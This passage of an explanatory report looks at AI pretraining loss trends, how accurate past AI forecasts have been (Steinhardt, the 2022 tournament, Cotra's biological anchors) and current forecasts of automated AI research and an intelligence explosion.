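Anthropic's figures are a partial check, because they come from different models and test data. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

Ord's worry becomes a bit less plausible if two companies see loss fall faster on two different samples, although both may have added more code to their training data at about the same time. The years before 2026 are more informative, because Anthropic was lowering its loss while OpenAI was not. OpenAI's flat stretch therefore can't have come from a limit that applied to everyone, such as a general shortage of text or a method that had stopped producing gains. This fits gw's view that OpenAI had a problem of its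 own.

The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly, because they used different test data and some text is easier to predict. They also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without any improvement in prediction. Suppose one company's model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.91. The negative logarithms for the whole file then add up to 910. If another company's model predicts the file equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 910 divided by 1,300, or 0.70. A model no better than GPT-4 would therefore appear to be in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

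Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and several people at OpenAI quickly replied that this is not hard to do. The two companies would still have to use the same text, and neither is likely to give the other its private code.

### What the loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as 127 and 149, and says that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists o3 at 147, which still leaves a gain of 20 points in 11 months. The gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4 was about as large by Epoch AI's scores, but OpenAI needed a far larger base model to achieve it.

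Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, has seen the same thing at Anthropic. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning raised its models' ECI scores a great deal while the loss hardly moved, and concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable.

A pair of models picked because their losses match will exaggerate how little the loss matters. Ivanov estimated its share more systematically, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the formula

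$$\text{ECI} \approx a - bL + 6.9\,t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, corrected for differences in tokens, $t$ is the release date in years, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. Of two models with equally good bases, the one released a year later should score 6.9 points higher, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open score rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52 percent of that progress happened at a fixed loss, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

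Better base models contributed roughly the other half. The loss is therefore a useful guide to ability, but it doesn't replace measuring ability directly. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models. The release date in his formula also reflects everything that improved over those 18 months, from better reinforcement learning to models working for longer, so the 52 percent can't be credited to any one method. Epoch AI has had the same difficulty with the arrival of reasoning models, because companies increased reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer within a few months of each other.

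### Why didn't the scores jump in 2026?

If half of all progress comes from a lower loss, scores should have risen noticeably faster once OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast. METR finds no such acceleration in either the ECI or its own index. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's best model gained 3.5 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the usual rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, about ten points more than GPT-5.4 Pro. That is a faster rate of gain, but far less than seven times as fast.

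On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in the quality of the base model and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model trained to work at length may therefore score higher than another model with the same loss. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so either kind of progress can raise its score. The share of progress that came from each has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

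This hypothesis fits 2024 and 2025 well. The loss was flat, reasoning models were learning to use long chains of reasoning, and OpenAI's scores sped up, as nostalgebraist observed. If scores kept rising at about the same rate in 2026 while the base models improved much faster, the hypothesis also requires that the gains from long reasoning slowed at the same time. That could have happened, since Ord and Epoch AI had both predicted that the rapid growth of reinforcement learning would become too expensive to continue. METR presents the hypothesis only as a possibility. One could test it by limiting every model to short answers and scoring them again. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should be fairly flat until early 2026, apart from GPT-4.5, and then climb.

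The tests may also be missing some of the improvement. The wave of mathematical results came in the months after the loss began to fall quickly, and an index built from many benchmarks gives little weight to proofs of open problems. Don't Worry About the Vase takes the loss figures as further evidence that capabilities are accelerating. METR's puzzle is a good reason to be cautious about that claim, but it doesn't disprove it, because nobody knows how many ECI points a given fall in loss should produce at this level.

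### The missing floor

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss of its test code, and the company may not know it either. The floor must be lower than the best loss any model has reached, which leaves a wide range. The next table shows what three invented floors would imply. It assumes that the removable part of the loss falls as a power law of compute with the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit, about 0.18, so that ten times the compute removes about a third of it:

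| Assumed floor | Share of GPT-4's removable loss gone at 0.76 | Further compute needed to get from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 2.5 times |
| 0.60 | 48% | 25 times |
| 0.65 | 58% | 290 times |

That exponent comes from ordinary text and older methods, and better algorithms would provide part of the improvement, so the last column is only an illustration. But the range is so wide that we can't tell from OpenAI's curve alone whether the next step is routine or almost out of reach.

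The curve's recent slope doesn't help much in estimating the floor. A decline of 0.156 a year would take the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. The loss could keep falling at that rate for some time if the floor is 0.30, but the decline would have to slow soon afterwards if the floor is 0.65. That slowdown would look like the plateau sceptics have been expecting, even if the removable loss still followed its power law perfectly.

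The floor matters just as much to those who expect new abilities. Gwern argued that the last bits of loss a model removes reflect the deepest learning, so its gains should depend on how much of the remaining loss it removes. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15 percent of the remaining loss if the floor is 0.30, and 64 percent if it is 0.65. With a floor of 0.65, Pachocki's window would contain most of what models still have to learn from text of this kind, at enormous expense, while with a floor of 0.30 it would be one modest step among many.

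OpenAI could narrow the range by training several base models of the same design with different, known amounts of compute and measuring how the loss curve bends. It would also have to state how much of the surrounding code each model was given, since the loss floor depends on that too.

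## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Unlike Pachocki, some forecasters since 2020 have named a test, a date and a number, and enough of the dates have passed to compare their forecasts with the results. Most underestimated how quickly scores in mathematics and general knowledge would rise. Some predicted faster progress than occurred, including several who expected a great deal from scaling.

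### Extending GPT-3's graphs

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, tried to predict which of GPT-3's skills would keep improving with size. OpenAI had published results on 63 tests and subtests for eight model sizes. The post extended the trend on each graph, mostly by eye, and warned that predictions from only eight data points were very uncertain.

About half the skills looked likely to level off. They included HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Trivia, arithmetic and the science questions in ARC looked likely to keep improving.

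The optimistic half held up better. On ARC's harder questions, GPT-3 scored about 52 percent and GPT-4 about 96 percent, by OpenAI's figures. But HellaSwag and WiC didn't level off either. GPT-3 scored 79 percent on HellaSwag and GPT-4 scored 95, and PaLM beat chance on WiC in 2022 after GPT-3 had failed to. The WiC result fits a commenter's suggestion in 2020 that some of the flat scores might start to rise at a size just beyond GPT-3's. GPT-4 also had better training data and methods than GPT-3, so its scores don't isolate the effect of size.

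Another commenter was too optimistic. He predicted that before the end of 2020 a large company other than OpenAI would release a text model with one to five trillion parameters and let customers use it, but no such model came out that year. He had declined to bet on part of this prediction at even odds because betting made him nervous.

### Half marks in mathematics, three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI score on each of four tests. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, which his own group had published. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of the problems. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, and just over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

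Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored 68. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, but slower in recognising pictures altered to fool the system.

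Much of the forecasters' error on MATH was due to luck. On the day the question closed, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 percent. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. The forecasters' main mistake was giving such a large jump almost no chance.

Hypermind's software may have made this worse by limiting how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a special interest in AI, about $2,500 for forecasts made without that limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026.

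Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. By June 2023 the records were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a second year in which forecasters underestimated progress, which is true of Hypermind but not of Steinhardt or Metaculus.

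Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could also check whether his forecasts were right for the reasons he gave. He credits most of the gain on MMLU to larger models and more training. He thinks a good part of the gain on MATH came from training GPT-4 to write out its solutions step by step, a method that had raised another model's score on school maths problems from 74 to 82 percent. An accurate forecast of a score can therefore be poor evidence about scaling, because a change of method may have produced the score.

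Outsiders were also at a disadvantage. One participant in these contests says he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

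| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row. The four outcomes are far from independent, since a model that gets much better at mathematics will do better on both MATH and the Olympiad, so together they are closer to one or two surprises than to four. If they were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

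Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

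Forecasts of test scores have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on a test of AI research engineering. They were close on two tests of programming and computer use. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI noticed that some respondents had based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the challenges looked instead of extending the trend in scores.

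### From brains to a date

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

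Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out six ways of doing this, with her weight for each:

| Basis of comparison | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
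| The same speed, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A network that computes as fast as a brain, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| What all nervous systems computed over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The numbers of operations are rough central values, and Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six are too low. The horizon is how much experience a model needs before it is possible to tell whether a change made it better or worse. That takes about a second for predicting the next word but might take years for learning to run a company, and each lesson would then need far more computation. Cotra's short horizon goes up to about 17 minutes of experience, her medium one to 12 days and her long one to 32 years.

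The other half of the model estimates what a developer could afford in year $t$:

$$C(t) = S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t)$$

Here $S$ is spending on the largest training run, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $A$ is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result since 2020.

Cotra assumed spending of $1 billion on a training run in 2025. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. If that number doubles every two and a half years, a dollar buys four times as many in 2025, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms improve at the same pace, the run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. The medium-horizon network needs about 19 million times more, which is 24 doublings. If spending doubles every two years and the other two factors every two and a half, effective computation doubles 1.3 times a year,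 so a developer could afford to train the network in about 2044.

Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements, limiting how far prices could fall and capping spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She got a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050.

Two years later she moved it to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. Her main reason, in Cotra (2022), *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that AI might only have to automate AI research, since faster research would soon lead to the rest. A model could perhaps learn to program from short-horizon tasks and a lot of data. She also noted that deep learning had not stalled in those two years, and that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

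### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong?

Cotra's 2020 figures imply 4 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest training run of 2025. Training Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. She overestimated spending, which was in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive known run, well short of a billion, and she underestimated how much computation each dollar would buy.

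The superforecasters' estimates of the inputs to Cotra's model were less accurate. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that companies had already spent more than that by 2023. Their forecasts of chip prices were also too pessimistic. Using their figures in the model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

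Cotra's large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares her assumption of about 30 percent improvement a year with Epoch AI's later estimate of 200 percent, or a tripling. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a broad, vaguely defined goal. She wrote in her report that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and nostalgebraist had complained about that.

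Changing only this input in the calculation above moves the date a long way:

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Medium-horizon network affordable in about |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 2044 |
| 1.9-fold | 2037 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2032 |

The middle row uses the combined gain from better data and training recipes that Patel and Han measured in small models. So Cotra's figure was clearly too low, but it is less clear by how much.

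Alexander also cites a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson built in 2023 to include AI's help with AI research and John Crox updated in 2025. Alexander says that using Epoch AI's numbers brings the model's date to 2030. But Crox reports in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* that those numbers alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. His central case reaches 2028 only by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research, which he admits is hard to ground in evidence. The 2030 date is the average over his scenarios.

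A reader of Alexander's post suggested a less flattering explanation for the late date. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that she had little freedom to choose, because hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress at the time. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision shortened the timeline through several other changes, so she did have some freedom. This is a fair point about the model's flexibility, but it isn't evidence about her motives.

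Reviewers can score the forecast's inputs, but it is too early to score its date. Most of its comparisons with the brain are also untested, except the lowest. The largest training runs of 2025 passed that comparison's threshold of 10²⁸ operations by 2020 standards, if algorithms improved at either of the faster rates, yet the world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years. However, Cotra gave that comparison only 5 percent of the weight, and her model dates when someone could afford the training, which may be some time before the economic effects.

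Alexander thinks METR's results rule out the short horizon as well, because models can already do tasks that take people hours but have not transformed the economy. But METR measures the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. A model that learned from short feedback may still manage long tasks, as her revision suggested.

### Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus often predicts that a weakness will persist, which is easier to get right than predicting a score. He would probably have won the bet about GPT-4's failures that he offered Alexander in 2022, but Alexander expected those failures too, so the outcome doesn't favour either of them.

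In March 2024, Marcus made a riskier forecast. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level by the end of the year but no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Several companies did catch up with GPT-4, and GPT-5 didn't arrive that year, but he didn't foresee the improvement from reasoning models such as o1.

His larger wagers are still open. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would pass no more than two of five tests by the end of 2029, but Musk didn't accept. A later bet, with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027. Both lists include turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. AI had come close to that by October 2026, when OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of its new results. The list offered to Musk also includes a physical task, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

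### What did people expect too soon?

In 2022 Gwern forecast that size alone would stop the largest image models from being fooled by doctored pictures. He later noted that this was not yet proven and that researchers had largely abandoned the question when they turned to smaller models. Steinhardt's forecasters had been too optimistic about the same weakness. Gwern also concedes that nobody yet uses the continual learning he had expected.

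In surveys, AI researchers have predicted some abilities too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a 2016 survey and found that AI still couldn't handle telephone banking as well as a human, though the median forecast for this was 2022. The forecast for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes was right to within a year. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, researchers surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI was years away from writing a good school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert.

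Villalobos and colleagues' first forecast of a text shortage was too early as well.

Forecasts that underestimated progress were mostly about written tests with definite answers, while those that overestimated it were more often about reliability under attack, learning that lasts, or doing a whole job. This fits what reinforcement learning is good at, but the sample is small and uneven. Many of the famous misses were on two tests, MATH and MMLU, and companies were trying hard to raise scores on both. Few people wrote down equally precise forecasts about memory or learning on the job, so we know much less about how well anyone can predict those.

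### Why a correct score forecast doesn't settle the argument

Someone can predict a score exactly and still be wrong about what it measures. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 questions closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 percent on MATH, far above the record of 69.6 percent without such help. A commenter explained that the rules excluded running code because the answer in some competitions is a whole number below 1,000, so a person could write a short program to try them all and get the mark without solving the problem as the test intended.

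*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more forecasting contests over six to 24 months, partly to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. The tournament gives little reason to expect this to work, because participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not differ noticeably from the others in their views about the dangers of the coming century.

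Answers to long-range questions also depend on the wording. The superforecasters' median probability was 13 percent for artificial general intelligence by 2070, and 3.75 percent for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year. About 26 percent of them gave general intelligence at least even odds by 2070, but when the question was worded differently, about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The two extra years can't explain much of that difference.

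Cotra's 2020 forecast bears more directly on human-like ability. She assumed that models would not easily acquire the human ability to master a new skill from little experience, and in 2022 she judged that they still hadn't. She didn't count GPT-3's translating a sentence after two examples, because the model already knew both languages and a bilingual person would understand the task at once. She wanted to see a model learn to play an unfamiliar video game decently in a few hours, or do well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Qwen3 read 36 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times more than that, so a high score on MATH or MMLU doesn't show whether a model could pass her second test.

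## What do forecasters and researchers expect of further scaling now?

Forecasters have changed their minds quickly in both directions since the first reasoning models came out. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, people grew sceptical during 2025 that artificial general intelligence was close, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research, and each generation builds a better one faster than the last.

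According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models for now. They disagree about whether scaling will eventually produce a system that can do whatever a human expert can, or whether current methods lack something that more data and compute can't supply.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

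The most specific forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In early 2026 it forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He had come to think that METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half. He also lowered the level of ability he required, from an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take a year.

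Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about an hour in February 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 11 more doublings, which would last until late 2029 at four months each. This forecast's median of mid-2028 therefore assumes that the doublings will get faster.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that $u-1$ doubles at regular intervals, where $u$ is the speed-up and $u=1$ means AI gives no help. To use invented numbers, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI and the doubling time is six months, they would work 2, 3 and 5 times as fast after 6, 12 and 18 months.

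The big change came in November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused 80 percent of the speedup, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues use that figure for AI's contribution. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

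They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much people say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
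| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of the methods start from METR's report, Anthropic's own figures or people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues admit that people's estimates may be too high. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives a much smaller AI contribution, about 1.2.

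The last row of the table is the least reliable. Even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the simulated futures that match that speed-up therefore means keeping those with the most extreme settings. This is a sensible correction if METR's estimate is right, but it selects the wrong futures if the estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

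This forecast can be tested soon. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice the old rate in mid-2027, the February date will look badly wrong. The rest of the table will be wrong if no company has such a system by late 2028. A deliberate pause would leave the forecast untested.

Others who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that a small error in estimating how fast an exponential is accelerating leads to a large error in the predicted date. He also thinks many people were only catching up with what the companies had been saying about themselves for months.

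In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander uses a less demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, but still thinks it is less likely to arrive so soon. He gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He argues that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work, but it is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and is poor at acting on its own. He thinks METR's time horizons suggest that these faults are shrinking.

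### Are today's base models already good enough?

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training can turn today's base models into superhuman researchers, in which case it would hardly matter whether pretraining can improve further. They add that such a researcher could most likely build smarter systems even if nobody were allowed to train a base model with a lower loss. They were responding to Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen and colleagues support such limits but warn that companies could game them, since a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing it. They also warn that unused advances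 in algorithms would accumulate and allow a sudden leap later.

Larsen and colleagues are guessing about base models, and the evidence is mixed. Ivanov found that about half of the progress in open models happened at a fixed loss, which shows that post-training and other methods can improve models a great deal. But the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning rose with a larger base model. A company could test the guess by keeping one base model for a year and spending everything on post-training. If its scores flattened while a rival with a better base model moved ahead, Larsen and colleagues would probably be wrong.

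### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Automating AI research would make progress faster, but it would cause an explosion only if each step of progress took less time than the last. Suppose one year's worth of progress improves AI's research so much that the next year's worth takes nine months, and each later step also takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the steps together would take no more than four years, however many there were. No real process could do this forever, so the question is how far it would get before something stopped it. If each step instead took slightly longer than the last, progress would slow down again, though it could still be much faster than today's.

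Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into three stages and considers the evidence from Anthropic on each, holding the supply of computing power fixed.

The loop begins with better models doing more research. Davidson changed his mind most about this step, because useful research labour at Anthropic rose far more than he would have expected from a gain in ability worth about two years of ordinary progress.

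Turning that labour into research results also requires chips for experiments. If research output grew only as the square root of labour when the number of chips stayed the same, a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress would take almost three times as much labour, which is why Lifland and colleagues consider 1.7 more significant than it sounds. Davidson notes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without any faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The doubling doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and researchers could not find those without more compute, however many AI assistants they had.

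Finally, research results have to lead to better models. METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to progress in late 2025, which suggests to Davidson that progress had become easier to make. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role must believe this even more strongly, unless Anthropic also sped up its hiring or its purchases of chips for experiments. But if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, progress became easier only once, and the loop is no stronger than it was.

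Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is still uncertain, and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project. His view would be weaker if AI did a growing share of the research at a leading company while the company's models kept improving at the same rate, because that would suggest that chips are what limits progress.

### What scale might not supply

Researchers who doubt that current methods are enough often point out how little experience people need to learn a skill. A writer for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, and evolution may have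 supplied some of the rest. But that is close to the sceptics' own point, since they want to know what people learn in those 16 years that models do not learn from text.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a model of how the world works. Language models predict each word, and most video models predict each pixel, including much detail that doesn't matter. His alternative first compresses what it sees into a more abstract description, then predicts how that description will change. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which works this way, let a robot move objects it had never seen before. A second part of LeCun's proposed system would act, observe the consequences and apply what it learned to other situations. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach further.

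Some evidence supports LeCun's view. *Transformer* describes a network that learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, although its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. The Othello experiments are evidence against his view, so text prediction seems to produce sound models of some worlds and not others. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, compares today's versions to GPT-2. They need far more data, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks, which is harder to find than text, so this approach also depends partly on scaling. LeCun's view would be hard to defend if a language model with no separate world model learned to carry out long and unfamiliar physical tasks reliably.

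David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, objects to the reliance on human data. His AlphaZero beat specialised programs at several games after learning entirely from its own play, and in April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for a company that hopes to reach superintelligence the same way. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of life lacks, and nobody has shown that learning from scratch works without them.

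Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that more data can make denser but that will always have holes. He thinks it can only recombine what it has stored, so he wants to join it to a program that manipulates explicit concepts, much as Gary Marcus has long proposed. His company's first demonstration was a strong, light, flexible sheet inspired by butterfly wings. When a writer and an editor at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, so the demonstration doesn't show that the added program was needed. OpenAI's proofs of open problems also challenge Cao's view. He could say that they recombine known methods, but so do most proofs by mathematicians, and he would have to name an invention that he doesn't expect from a language model.

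Ilya Sutskever has been vaguer about what is missing. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field is now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". His view would look wrong if the best models of the next few years came mainly from larger versions of today's training runs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach artificial general intelligence with some innovation, but gives a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

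### The Stanford panel and the bear case

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member 2026 panel. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but thinks the method is running into limits on data and compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

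This describes 2024 and 2025 well. It fits 2026 less well, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that year, and the best estimates of the text supply leave room for considerably larger training runs. The panel's last takeaway is that, if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did, so the panel was not forecasting a plateau in what AI can do. None of the 12 takeaways gives a date or a probability, and because the members wrote the text jointly, it doesn't show how many of them held each view.

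In *A Bear Case*, the forum writer Thane Ruthenis (2025) made a bolder sceptical forecast. He expected language models to become useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s without becoming general intelligence or replacing human labour across the board. He thought someone would then find a different approach, probably in that decade, with possibly drastic results. He expected progress to continue and did not predict that pretraining would stop working, but he thought none of the known ways of improving models would be enough, because models lose track on problems that need long chains of inference.

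Ruthenis wrote in March 2025 that he was not fully committed to this view and was waiting to see more agents. The agents that followed are evidence against his view in programming and mathematics, where models now stay on track through very long tasks. They are weaker evidence against his main claim, because reinforcement learning suits those fields. METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed in late 2026, which is the kind of failure he would expect. A superhuman AI researcher built with today's methods in 2027 would refute him.

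### Would a missing idea cause a long delay?

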